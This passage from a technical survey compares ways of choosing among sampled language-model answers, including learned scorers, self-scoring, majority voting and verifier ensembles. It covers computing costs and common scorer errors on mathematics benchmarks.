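where c(u) is the option's computing cost, as a fraction of the maximum budget, and ε(u) is the typical error of such estimates on held-out problems. Suppose the estimates are 0.62 for the verifier's choice, 0.70 for the vote and 0.71 for drawing more samples at 15% of the budget. With λ = 0.02 and no error term, drawing more samples is worth 0.71 − 0.003 = 0.707, so the controller draws them.

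Liang and Kawaguchi also ran the verifier and the vote with fixed pool sizes. The next table gives each method's accuracy, averaged over MATH and AIME 2025.

| Candidates | Verifier's top choice | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 69.9% | 69.9% |
| 32 | 70.9% | 72.3% |
| 48 | 72.6% | 73.5% |

The verifier was as accurate as the vote at 16 candidates and less accurate in larger pools, though its own accuracy didn't drop as the pool grew. The controller averaged 72.6%, about the same as a vote over 32 candidates and 0.9 points below a vote over 48, but it needed less computation than either. It therefore learned when to stop sampling, but it didn't choose answers better than a large vote.

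A simpler rule based on the verifier's margin did worse, averaging 70.1%. The margin correlated only moderately (0.43) with how much better the best option was than the next best, so a large margin is a weak reason to ignore the vote. The controller could follow the verifier or the vote, but it could not combine them in a weighted vote, the kind of rule that did best in Montgomery and colleagues' tests.

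### Results from OpenAI and Anthropic

The experiments above mostly used small open models. Two AI companies have published results for their own leading models, though both models are now well behind the best available. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives three accuracies for o1, the company's first reasoning model, on the two 2024 AIME papers:

- 74% with one sample per problem;
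- 83% with majority voting over 64 samples;
- 93% after reranking 1,000 samples with a learned scoring function.

The last step changed both the selection method and the number of samples, so the ten-point gain can't be credited to the scorer alone. A vote over 1,000 samples would have separated the two effects. Zhao and colleagues found that a vote barely changed between 200 and 1,000 samples, so o1's vote would probably have stayed near 83%. If so, the scorer beat a vote over the same 1,000 samples, but it might not have done so with 64. OpenAI doesn't give the scorer's size or training data, and "reranking" could mean either best-of-N or a weighted vote.

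The gain from voting also varied greatly between tests. On GPQA, 64 votes raised o1's accuracy only from 77.3% to 78.0%, and on the biology questions accuracy fell from 69.2% to 68.4%. On the full set, voting raised the accuracy of an earlier version, o1-preview, by five points.

OpenAI also used a learned scorer in programming, with a version of o1 that had extra training for contests. At the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, the system generated many programs for each problem and could submit 50. It chose them using the contest's public tests, tests that the model wrote, and a learned scoring function. This earned 213 points, while submitting programs at random would have earned 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the score was 362, so the selection method recovered only part of what the samples could have earned. The figures don't show how much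 the learned scorer contributed.

Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) describes a similar test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GPQA. The model scored 84.8% overall and 96.5% on the physics questions, using a learned scoring model and computation equivalent to 256 independent samples, each with up to 64,000 tokens of deliberation. Anthropic plotted the scoring model, majority voting and coverage together, and found that accuracy with the scoring model kept improving after majority voting leveled off.

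This result is more informative than the o1 result because it compares the methods over a range of sample counts. It suggests that a learned scorer's lead over voting can grow with the number of samples when the generator is strong, whereas Montgomery and colleagues' small scorer did worse than voting in large pools unless they combined the two. But Anthropic doesn't describe the scoring model's size or training. It also suggests having a second copy of Claude check the work but gives no results for this, so the scorer's advantage over self-checking is unknown for this model.

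## Comparisons at equal computing cost

Most of the experiments so far gave every method the same number of candidates. That is fair when scoring takes almost no computation, but a method that writes a long check of every candidate can use more computation on checking than on sampling. Voting could use that checking computation to draw more candidates instead.

### Counting the cost

Suppose the same model writes the solutions and the checks, and a check is λ times as long as a solution. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, count the cost of N solutions with M checks each, in units of one solution, as

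$$C=N(1+\lambda M)$$

A vote over 32 candidates takes 32 units of compute, where one unit is the compute needed to generate one candidate. If checks are as long as solutions, checking each candidate once raises the total to 64 units, and checking each one 32 times raises it to 1,056.

Scoring methods that generate no text need less computation than those that do, but they can still add to the total. A model with P parameters performs about 2P arithmetic operations per token, whether it is processing the token as input or generating it. A scorer with 1.5 billion parameters therefore adds at most about 5% to the operations of a 32-billion-parameter generator. A scorer as large as the generator, like Korman's, roughly doubles them. Korman's scorer nearly tied with the vote on GSM8K but used about twice as many operations. P(True) adds a similar number of operations unless the system reuses its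 intermediate results from generating the candidate. Log-probability and small scorers that take activations as input add little or nothing.

### A small scorer and a large written verifier

Montgomery and colleagues measured these computing costs on AIME 2025 problems, comparing their 1.5-billion-parameter scorer with Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter model that writes out its checks. Heimdall started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the model that generated the candidates, but Shi and Jin (2025, *Heimdall*) then trained it by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when its verdict matched the label and −1 when it didn't. Because this training makes Heimdall a learned scorer too, the comparison doesn't measure an advantage over self-scoring.

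The table gives the average cost per problem with 32 candidates. The times are for a single Nvidia H100 graphics processor.

| Stage | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling 32 candidates | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1,434 seconds |
| Small scorer | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.66 seconds |
| Heimdall, one check each | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | – |
| Heimdall, two checks each | about 6.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3,424 seconds |

The small scorer added 2% to the operations and 0.1% to the running time. One Heimdall check per candidate added 155% to the operations, and two checks more than tripled the total running time. The gap is wider in running time than in operations because the processor spends much of its time moving data when a model writes token by token.

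At equal compute, Heimdall with one check per candidate performed worse than the small scorer with either weighted or pessimistic voting, for pools of up to 128 candidates. With two checks per candidate, its best setting, Heimdall outperformed the small scorer above about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 22.5 minutes, per problem. That budget covers about 34 candidates with the small scorer, or eight or nine with two Heimdall checks each.

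The small scorer's largest lead, 15.3 points, came at 13.8 minutes. In that time, Heimdall could check only about two candidates twice, while the small scorer could choose among about 17. At 15.7 minutes, when Heimdall could check four candidates, the lead had fallen to 2.8 points. The first few extra candidates add little time because the processor can write several solutions in parallel. One candidate took 273 seconds and four took 288. The 15.3-point lead therefore reflects the difficulty of working with two candidates more than the quality of the scorers.

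Written verification can keep improving accuracy after a vote has leveled off. With 256 solutions per problem and 64 checks of each, Shi and Jin reached 83.3% on AIME 2025, while the vote leveled off at 70%, a difference of four of the 30 problems. If checks are as long as solutions, verification took 16,640 long generations per problem, 65 times as many as the 256 for the vote. More votes would not have closed the gap, so the extra computation did improve accuracy.

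### Written checks against a larger vote

Singhi and colleagues compared written verification with majority voting over a wide range of computing budgets. The verifiers for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B were learned scorers, made by fine-tuning a copy of each model on checks written by GPT-4o. Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning model QwQ-32B were tested with self-scoring, in which each model judged its own candidates with only a prompt.

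Singhi and colleagues found that, with Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, best-of-N with 32 checks per candidate matched majority voting with a quarter as many solutions. However, it used about 16 times as much computation. Each check could be twice as long as a solution, so generating a solution and checking it 32 times took as much computation as generating 65 solutions. When they also varied the number of checks, verification needed at least 8 times as much computation as voting to match it.

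The next table gives these multiples for each model. Both columns compare verification with the vote at its best.

| Generator | Verifier | Test set | Computation to match the vote | Computation for a larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | fine-tuned copy | MATH | 8× | 128× for 3.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | fine-tuned copy | AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× for nearly double |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | fine-tuned copy | MATH | 64× | 512× for 5.4% |
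| Llama-3.3-70B | itself | MATH | 4× | 64× for 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | itself | GPQA | – | 256× for 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B | itself | AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× for 2.5% |

Some of the gains are small. The MATH test had 128 problems and the GPQA test had 64, so self-scoring gained at most about two problems on each. On AIME 2025, a 2.5% gain is less than one problem. The gains were larger on hard problems, and on the hardest level of MATH the fine-tuned Llama verifier beat the vote by up to 30% in relative terms.

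The rows don't show whether training a verifier is worthwhile, because the trained and prompted verifiers were used with different generators. A separate test used Llama-3.1-8B for both verifiers. The fine-tuned copy reached the same accuracy as the prompted original with up to 16 times less computation, even though its checks could be twice as long. For a model of this size, training therefore improves written verification for the same amount of computation. The test did not compare the 70-billion-parameter model's judgments with those of a trained copy.

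The multiples depend on two choices in the experiment. The formula for compute used the maximum permitted lengths of solutions and checks instead of their actual lengths. The experiment also used the verifiers' scores for best-of-N selection, and weighted or pessimistic voting might have matched the plain vote with less compute.

A strong model can still benefit from self-scoring when a lot of computation is available. In Zhao and colleagues' AIME test, generating and checking the 200 candidates took as much computation as generating 10,200 solutions, if a check is as long as a solution and the pairwise comparisons are not counted. Voting accuracy had leveled off long before that many solutions, so self-verification would still have led if both methods had used roughly the same computation.

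Anyone who uses checks has to divide the computing budget, C, between generating solutions and checking them. Singhi and colleagues found that, for Llama-3.1-8B, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39. Ten times the budget therefore means about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each. Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.3-70B and Heimdall also did best when the number of solutions grew faster than the number of checks per solution.

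### Combining many weak verifiers

A strong judgment doesn't have to come from one expensive verifier. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, built Weaver, which combines up to 33 open reward models and language-model judges. It turns each score into a pass or a fail. If the verifiers err independently, the odds that a candidate is correct are

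$$\frac{p}{1-p}\prod_{i\,\text{passes}}\frac{t_i}{f_i}\prod_{i\,\text{fails}}\frac{1-t_i}{1-f_i}$$

where tᵢ and fᵢ are verifier i's true-positive and false-positive rates, and p is the share of correct candidates. A reliable verifier has a large effect on the odds and a poor one has almost none.

Weaver can estimate these rates without labeling every candidate, because accurate verifiers tend to agree with each other. Suppose that half the candidates are correct and that three verifiers have accuracies a, b and c on correct and incorrect candidates alike. The first two agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), and twice this probability minus one equals (2a − 1)(2b − 1). If verifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of candidates, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then

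$$(2a-1)^2=\frac{0.48\times0.32}{0.24}=0.64$$

and a is 0.9, provided that the verifier is better than guessing. The other two accuracies come out at 0.8 and 0.7. Weaver solves a more general version of these equations for all its verifiers, using labels for about 1% of the problems to estimate p.

The weak point is the assumption that verifiers err independently, since they share many errors. In *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026), an earlier method that relies on independence did worse than averaging the scores in 7 of 10 settings. FUSE instead adjusts each verifier's pass mark until the verdicts look as independent as possible. It can test this without labels because independent errors would produce a particular pattern in the correlations among groups of two and three verifiers. It then estimates each verifier's accuracy separately for each question and fits a weighting of the original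 scores.

Lee and colleagues compared the methods on Weaver's own data, with 100 candidates per problem from Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Weaver and logistic regression (a standard way to fit weights) used labels for 5% of the problems.

| Method | MATH-500, 70B | MATH-500, 8B | GPQA, 70B | GPQA, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 82.4% | 69.6% | 47.4% | 30.5% |
| Average of all verifiers | 92.4% | 75.2% | 60.1% | 37.8% |
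| FUSE | 92.8% | 83.9% | 66.8% | 40.5% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 74.8% | 66.4% | 47.1% |
| Logistic regression | 96.2% | 88.0% | 69.3% | 35.9% |
| Coverage | 98.6% | 99.2% | 81.0% | 95.2% |

For the 70B generator on MATH-500, a plain average of the verifiers gave most of the gain over voting. Logistic regression did best in both mathematics columns, using labels for only 25 problems. Avoiding labels saves little in mathematics, where a program can label the answers, but it matters more in subjects where experts must do the labeling.

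Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tested self-verification in the style of Zhao and colleagues on their candidates. For the 70B generator on MATH-500, it reached 78.1%, barely above a single attempt, while Weaver reached 93.4%. For the 8B generator, self-verification reached 71.4% and Weaver 80.0%. These are large advantages for learned scorers, but they come from a whole collection of models. Only the smaller generator gained much from self-verification, which is odd because self-judgment usually improves with size. The prompts may not have suited the larger one.

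Combining verifiers helped much less on very hard questions. Lee and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question from Gemini 3 Pro Preview on a subset of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and kept only questions where at least one sampled answer was correct. Choosing at random got 52.1%, averaging seven verifiers got 51.4% and FUSE got 54.3%. FUSE's gain of about two points over random choice required 350 verifications per question.

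### Distilling the verifiers into a small scorer

Running all these verifiers takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a model with about 400 million parameters to predict Weaver's combined score. On GPQA, it kept 98.2% of Weaver's accuracy and added 0.57% to the computation needed to generate the candidates. The small model runs on one graphics processor, whereas each 70-billion-parameter verifier needs a machine with eight. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report the reduction in computation as both 99.97% and 97.3%. These figures are compatible if the first covers verification alone and the second includes generation.

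This is the most promising use of a small scorer in these comparisons, because the judgments that take the most computing are needed only for training. But the small model was trained on 80% of a benchmark's data and tested on the rest, so the result doesn't show that it would work on new kinds of questions. Lee and colleagues raise the same concern about any fixed distilled scorer. FUSE avoids this problem by estimating new weights for each question, but it has to run every verifier each time.

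### Checking only part of the pool

Checking only some candidates also saves computation, but there is no general rule for how many to check. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on using AI for discovery, shows that the best split between generating and checking depends on how quickly the chance of being correct falls down the ranking.

A system can also check individual claims that several candidates share. In the baker's problem, checking that 72 − 54 = 18 wouldn't help to choose between the answers 18 and 28, because it would support both equally. Checking whether the last 10 rolls belong in the total would distinguish between the two answers, and one check would cover all seven of those candidates.

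Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Evidence*, built a selector that records which candidates assert or deny each claim, then runs the check with the largest expected effect on the final choice per unit of computation. In the ideal case, where 16 candidates cover every combination of four yes-or-no claims, checking the four claims identifies the right candidate, while checking whole candidates one at a time could take 15 checks.

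The gains in practice were small. On four sets of questions about medical images, with 16 candidates each, the method beat majority voting by 0.26 to 0.58 points, and the difference was statistically clear on two of the sets. Compared with choosing claims to check at random, it was clearly better on only one set. Most checks of single claims carried little information, even though the judge was a much larger model than the generator. Zhang and colleagues also assumed a figure for the resources each check used, so the experiment doesn't measure a saving in time or computation.

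For AI agents that write software, *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) uses a small model to decide when checking is worthwhile. In one setting, a trained 4-billion-parameter model decided when to check, and a MiniMax model chose among the candidates. The agent solved 73.3% of tasks at 1.29 times the baseline cost. When the small model also chose among the candidates, the agent solved 72.0% at 1.24 times the baseline cost.

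If the judge is stronger than the generator, it may be better to have the judge answer the question itself. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found this for questions about videos in cases where seeing the candidates didn't help the judge. Answering directly was then more accurate, and it took less compute because the judge didn't have to read the candidates. Comparisons that use a large judge for a small generator should therefore include the judge's accuracy at answering directly as a baseline.

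### Costs outside the comparison

All these budgets count only the computation for answering a question, but a learned scorer also takes computation to prepare. Montgomery and colleagues sampled 320,000 solutions for their training set and discarded about 64% of them. One Heimdall check of 32 candidates takes about as much computation as sampling 50 more. If the training solutions took as much computation on average as the 32B generator's, producing all 320,000 took about as much as checking the candidates for 6,400 problems once. A service that answers millions of questions would soon save that much computation by using the learned scorer, but a researcher with a few hundred problems would not.

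The training data for Singhi and colleagues' fine-tuned verifiers also took a lot of work to produce. For each generator, GPT-4o checked four solutions to each of 7,500 problems, writing four checks per solution, for a total of 120,000 checks before filtering. GPT-4o also saw reference solutions, which someone had to write. The multiples in their comparison don't include any of this work. Weaver also used labels beyond its labeled 1%, because Saad-Falcon and colleagues first excluded reward models that did no better than chance on the benchmarks' training problems.

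Switching to a new generator can require additional work. Scorers that read activations need retraining, while scorers that read text often work without it. Heimdall was trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, but it was about 90% accurate in judging solutions from both DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Gemini, another language model first had to summarize each solution, which adds computation for every candidate. Self-scoring needs no retraining, but users still need some labeled problems to check that the score works for the new model.

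## Error studies on arithmetic and multi-step reasoning

More computation doesn't help a scorer that keeps giving the same wrong solutions the highest scores. In mathematics, learned scorers do this mainly because some of their training labels are wrong, they miss calculation errors, they rely on surface features of the text, and they are used on problems or generators unlike those in their training data. Self-scoring has only some of these weaknesses.

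### Faulty labels

Labeling training solutions by their final answers can mislabel both flawed and sound reasoning. A candidate for the baker's problem could add three numbers from the question, 6 + 12 + 10, and get 28. The reasoning is nonsense, but the answer matches, so a program labels the solution correct. Training then teaches the scorer to rank it above a careful solution with one slip near the end. Another candidate could reason perfectly but write its answer as "two dozen rolls and four more", which the same program might label incorrect.

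Li and Zhu measured how often a program that compares final answers with a reference rejects correct ones. The program looked for the final answer in several places, such as in a box or after the words "the answer is". A language model that could see the reference answer then reviewed the candidates the program had not matched. The review changed 7,788 of about 255,000 labels (3.1%), 7,650 of them from incorrect to correct and 138 from correct to incorrect. Matching errors typically involved fractions, square roots and answers with units.

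The imbalance comes partly from the procedure. The program's matches were meant to be final, so the review focused on candidates labeled incorrect. The review also compared only final answers, so it would not have caught the solution that adds 6, 12 and 10.

A 3% rate of labeling errors can do disproportionate harm when a scorer learns from pairs. Suppose a generator solves an easy problem in all 64 attempts, but the program rejects one answer because of its format. Training would skip this problem if the labels were accurate, because there would be no incorrect answer to pair with a correct one. The faulty label instead creates 63 pairs, each of which trains the scorer to prefer one correct solution to another. Li and Zhu's loss averages over the pairs within a problem, so this problem counts as much as one with real mistakes.

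Right answers reached by bad reasoning are harder to remove. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that automatic grading gave higher accuracy than grading by hand. The gap persisted at different sample counts, so selecting from more samples didn't get rid of the flawed solutions. On AIME problems, general-purpose models produced many more of these flawed solutions than models specialized in mathematics. Brown and colleagues had found sound reasoning behind most correct answers on GSM8K, so the problem seems to grow with difficulty.

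Self-scoring doesn't train a scorer on labels, so it avoids learning from faulty ones. This protection is only partial because developers often train generators with rewards for correct final answers, which also reward flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck. Faulty grading also affects both methods' test results. A self-judge that rejects the 6 + 12 + 10 solution gets no credit because the benchmark counts that solution as correct.

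### Slips in calculation

A hall has 23 rows of 17 seats. One evening 46 seats are empty, and everyone present has paid $4. How much money did the hall collect? One candidate solution multiplies 23 by 17 incorrectly.

| Quantity | Candidate | Correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| Seats | 23 × 17 = 381 | 23 × 17 = 391 |
| People | 381 − 46 = 335 | 391 − 46 = 345 |
| Dollars | 335 × 4 = 1,340 | 345 × 4 = 1,380 |

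The candidate uses the right operations, and its answer is a plausible size. The first line has one wrong digit. The last two lines are calculated correctly, but each starts from the result of the line before, so they carry the mistake forward. The sure way to find it is to multiply 23 by 17 again.

One wrong digit barely changes a score that averages over tokens. Suppose each solution has 40 tokens, and the generator assigned nearly all of them a probability of 0.95. For the middle digit of the product, it assigned 0.7 to the correct 9 and 0.25 to the incorrect 8. A third candidate has the correct product but uses an unusual word, to which the generator assigned 0.2.

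| Candidate | Mean log-probability |
|---|---|
| Correct product, usual wording | −0.059 |
| Wrong product, usual wording | −0.085 |
| Correct product, one unusual word | −0.098 |

The unusual word lowers the score more than the wrong digit does, so the wrong solution outranks a correct one.

A learned scorer could in principle redo the multiplication, but small models do this unreliably. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025), a different team from the one that proposed self-certainty, tested whether Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct could check calculations that add and subtract 3 to 10 three-digit numbers. For each length, they made 500 calculations with the right total and 500 with a total off by at most 5%. The model wrote out its check step by step, but its accuracy fell as the calculations got longer. Most of this decline disappeared when the model instead wrote a short program and a computer ran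 it.

Accumulating errors would produce such a decline. If a model gets each operation right 95% of the time, it gets a calculation with three numbers right 90% of the time and one with ten numbers right only 63% of the time.

Kang, Jeong and Cho offer a different explanation, based on memory. For numbers below 1,000, there are about two billion equations of the form a + b = c, true or false. They argue that a model without tools must store information on that scale to judge them all, while a model that can call a calculator doesn't need to store any. But their argument treats the equations as unrelated facts. A model that had learned to add column by column would need to store far less, so the argument doesn't set a firm limit on small models.

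The full system, T1, checks each candidate in two stages. The small model first writes four Python programs to test the candidate, which passes if at least one program accepts it. A scorer then rates the candidates that pass. The paper calls this self-verification because the generator and both checkers start from the same model. However, the checkers are fine-tuned on larger models' output, so they are learned scorers.

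The table shows how adding the programs changed a 1B model's written verdicts on MATH-500 solutions. The last two rows follow from the published figures.

| Measure | Written check | Written check and programs |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that were right | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Correct solutions accepted | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 18% | 8% |
| Ratio of the two acceptance rates | 4.3 | 8.9 |

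The programs wrongly rejected a few more correct solutions, but they accepted less than half as many wrong ones. With many samples to choose from, a pass/fail scorer multiplies the odds of picking a correct answer by the ratio of its acceptance rate for correct solutions to its acceptance rate for wrong ones. Running code roughly doubled that ratio.

With 64 candidates per problem on MATH-500, a 1B written verifier with programs outperformed an 8B one without them. The programs helped less on GSM8K, where the scorers already did well. For Llama-3.2-1B with a process reward model, they lowered accuracy on geometry and on the hardest level of MATH. Using a larger model to write the programs helped little. Programs from a 1B model gave the same verdict as GPT-4o-mini's programs 77% of the time, compared with 79% for an 8B model.

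Running code also catches only some errors. In the baker's problem, the wrong answer 64 comes from adding the last 10 rolls to the 54 sold. The sum 54 + 10 = 64 is correct, so a program that only repeats the candidate's calculations would accept the answer. To catch this mistake, the program would have to work out the answer from the question itself.

### Models that can add but accept wrong sums

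Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) show in *The Validation Gap* that self-scoring can be unreliable even for calculations that the generator can do itself. They gave four small models short word problems with worked solutions. Each problem required adding two one-digit numbers, and the models computed every sum correctly. They then inserted an error into the sum, into the concluding sentence, or into both, and had each model finish a statement about whether the solution was valid.

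The table gives the share of pairs in which a model both approved the correct solution and rejected the faulty one.

| Model | Error in the sum only | Error in the conclusion only |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.5% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 99.0% | 98.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 87.7% | 86.4% |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 89.5% | 89.4% |

All four models had serious difficulty when the same wrong number appeared in both the calculation and the stated answer, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell to 12.4% because it approved most of the faulty solutions. The error in the hall problem has the same form, since the wrong product, 381, appears on both the first and second lines.

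The cause is that the model compares the written sum with the conclusion before it has finished working out the correct sum. In the lower and middle layers, Bertolazzi and colleagues found *attention heads* (the separate units of a layer's attention mechanism) that respond when the digits of the sum match those of the conclusion. Swapping in the activations of six such heads from a solution whose numbers didn't match was enough to change Qwen2.5-1.5B's verdicts. The correct sum could be read from the model's activations only in higher layers.

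To test this explanation, the researchers took the activations from layer 22 at the sum's first digit and added them to layer 1 at its second digit. This gave the early layers access to the result from the later layer. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on the repeated errors rose by about 81%, evidently in percentage points, since the paper describes the gap as effectively closed. The change had little effect on errors that appeared only in the sum. The method requires access to the model's internals, so it is more useful for explaining the errors than for fixing them in practice.

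These models had to give their verdict in a single word, as in P(True). Writing out the check might catch more of these errors, although the T1 experiment shows that a 1B model still fails on long calculations. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested only one-digit additions and models with fewer than four billion parameters, so larger models may not have the same gap.

Token probabilities could catch these inserted errors better than a one-word verdict does. A generator that reliably computes 5 + 8 = 13 should give a very low probability to the 6 in 5 + 8 = 16. But a generator's own slips tend to occur where it is unsure, and it may then give the wrong digit a fair probability, as in the hall problem. Self-scoring therefore shares the learned scorer's weakness in calculation. It does worse with very small models, whose written checks Kang, Jeong and Cho found to be poor without fine-tuning.

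### Surface cues

A learned scorer can reduce its training loss by using any feature that tends to accompany correct solutions. In an example from *RRM* (2024), if people prefer the longer reply 80% of the time, a scorer can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens. The paper adds training examples that teach the scorer to ignore such features. Length can be informative in mathematics. Korman found that choosing the shortest reasoning worked well on Countdown, but the pattern may not hold for other problems.

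OpenAI suspected in 2021 that its scorers relied on coarse heuristics. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested this on learned scorers by removing the question, replacing it with one from another problem, or cutting out part of the solution. The table gives best-of-N accuracy averaged over four sets of mathematics problems. One generator is Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a 1.5B scorer and 16 candidates, and the other is Llama-3.2-1B, with an 8B scorer and 8 candidates.

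| Input to the scorer | Qwen generator | Llama generator |
|---|---|---|
| None (single attempt) | 64.4% | 24.8% |
| Question and solution | 66.5% | 35.2% |
| Solution only | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Question and first half of the solution | 64.6% | 32.6% |
| Another problem's question and the solution | 65.4% | 24.0% |

Without the question, the scorers kept about 80% of their gain for the Qwen generator and 70% for the Llama one. Some of this is reasonable, because solutions usually repeat the numbers in the question, and a wrong product is wrong whatever the question was. But other mistakes can't be detected without the question. For example, the candidate that answers 18 in the baker's problem makes no error in any line, but it leaves out the last 10 rolls.

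These scorers evidently compare the question with the solution, but the comparison adds little when they choose among candidates for the same problem. This is a weaker claim than that of Xu and colleagues, who conclude that the scorers assess whether a solution is coherent, not whether it follows from the question. A scorer that ignored the question would do equally well with the wrong one, yet supplying the wrong question eliminated the entire gain for the Llama generator. Replacing the numbers in the question with random ones also changed the scores more than removing the question did, especially on GSM8K. A good scorer should react to this change, because the old solution no longer answers the new question.

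Writing style matters too. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge whether mathematical proofs are valid. They had Gemini 3 Pro rewrite their test proofs in three styles without changing the logic.

| Style of the proofs | Model before training | Trained verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.6% | 76.8% |
| Textbook | 65.2% | 68.5% |
| Research article | 65.0% | 67.5% |
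| Online forum | 56.7% | 58.2% |

Both 8B models did worse on every rewritten version, and the trained one lost more. Part of the drop may come from real changes in the proofs. Forum posts tend to skip steps, so a proof rewritten as one may have gaps the original didn't, even though its label stayed the same.

The untrained model's losses suggest that a generator prompted to judge its own work would share this sensitivity to style. Scores from token probabilities are even more sensitive because they favor typical text. Training on labels can reduce some of this sensitivity, as it did for Korman's scorer on GSM8K problems where most candidates were wrong.

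### Harder problems and unfamiliar data

Scorers are difficult to train on hard problems because the generator produces few correct solutions to learn from. Li and Zhu trained their AIME scorers on only 20 problems, and with Qwen3-1.7B, best-of-8 solved 9% of the test problems. More training problems don't fully compensate. For the same generator, a scorer trained on 125 MATH-500 problems had a within-problem AUROC of 0.596, lower than the 0.612 of a scorer trained on 25 GSM8K problems. Self-scoring needs no correct examples, which may help explain why it matched or beat the learned scorer on AIME for the three larger generators.

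Training can also make a model worse on unfamiliar data. Yang and colleagues compared their 8B verifier with OPC-R1-8B, which other researchers had built from the same model using about 3,000 human-labeled proofs from the Open Proof Corpus.

| Model | ProofVerifier test set | Open Proof Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6% | 70.8% |
| OPC-R1-8B | 64.6% | 82.0% |
| ProofVerifier-8B | 76.8% | 75.7% |

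OPC-R1-8B gained 11 points on proofs like those it had trained on and lost 7 on the others. The labels in the two sets may also reflect different standards for a complete proof, and a scorer trained on one set would learn that set's standard. Prompted self-judgment avoids this failure because it isn't fitted to a particular set of labels.

Varied training data is the obvious remedy. ProofVerifier's data covered several contests, generators and ways of producing proofs. Accuracy fell from 76.8% to 74.1% with less varied generators, to 72.9% with fewer problem sources and to 69.9% with fewer ways of producing proofs. Each change also removed more than half of the training data, so the loss of variety may not explain the whole drop.

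### Pruning unfinished solutions

Some systems use a scorer during generation instead of waiting for complete solutions. In *beam search*, the generator writes several possible next steps, the scorer rates the partial solutions, and only the best ones continue. This can save computation on attempts that are unlikely to succeed, but it creates many more points at which a scoring error can do harm.

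*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares beam search with repeated sampling. Its outcome scorer predicts whether a partial solution will lead to the right answer, and its process scorer judges whether the steps are correct. The table gives the coverage of beam search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH. In the last row, neither the generator nor the scorer had trained on Level 5 problems.

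| Problems | Outcome scorer, 1 solution | Outcome scorer, 32 solutions | Process scorer, 1 solution | Process scorer, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Search did better than repeated sampling when each method produced one finished solution and much worse when each produced 32. The comparison favored search because, at every step, search generated eight options for each one it kept, and so generated far more text per finished solution.

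Yu and colleagues found that in 77 to 89% of the failed searches that used the outcome scorer, the generator had produced a workable partial solution at every step, but at some step the scorer kept none of the workable ones. They counted a partial solution as workable if at least one of several attempts to finish it reached the right answer. Some of those attempts may have succeeded by luck, so the share of failures caused by the scorer could be somewhat lower.

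The losses compound over a long solution. If the scorer keeps at least one workable path 95% of the time at each step, the chance that one remains after ten steps is only about 60%. Ranking finished solutions doesn't reduce coverage, because a bad choice leaves the correct candidate in the pool, where a vote or a better scorer could still select it. The main risk in ranking is that a rare wrong candidate gets an extreme score and is chosen. Since Yu and colleagues measured only coverage, their results don't show which method would give better final answers when a scorer has to pick one.

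They tried two ways of relying less on the scorer, each keeping eight of 64 partial solutions at a step. One picks the eight at random, favoring those with higher scores. This raised the share of steps that kept a workable partial solution by up to 6.1 points on MATH and up to 11.8 points on unfamiliar problems. The best MATH result came from a setting close to uniform random choice. Randomness may help because the eight highest-scoring partial solutions resemble one another and share the same mistake, while a random eight are more varied.

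The other method finishes each partial solution once and then has the same scorer rate the finished version. This gained 1.7 points on MATH and 6.0 on unfamiliar Level 4 problems, which suggests that finished solutions are somewhat easier to judge. Yu and colleagues didn't test self-scores. Pruning with a self-score would carry the same compounding risk, while using one only on finished candidates would avoid it.

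### Grading proofs

A proof problem often states the conclusion, so every candidate proof can end with the same correct sentence whether or not its argument is valid. Majority voting on final answers is then useless, and selection depends entirely on judging the reasoning.

Yang and colleagues' test set contains 141 valid and 97 flawed proofs. Their 8B verifier detected only 56 to 62% of the flawed ones, depending on the type of error.

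| Type of flaw | Share of flawed proofs | Detected before training | Detected after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unjustified assumption | 15.5% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| Gap in the logic | 56.7% | 42.7% | 56.8% |
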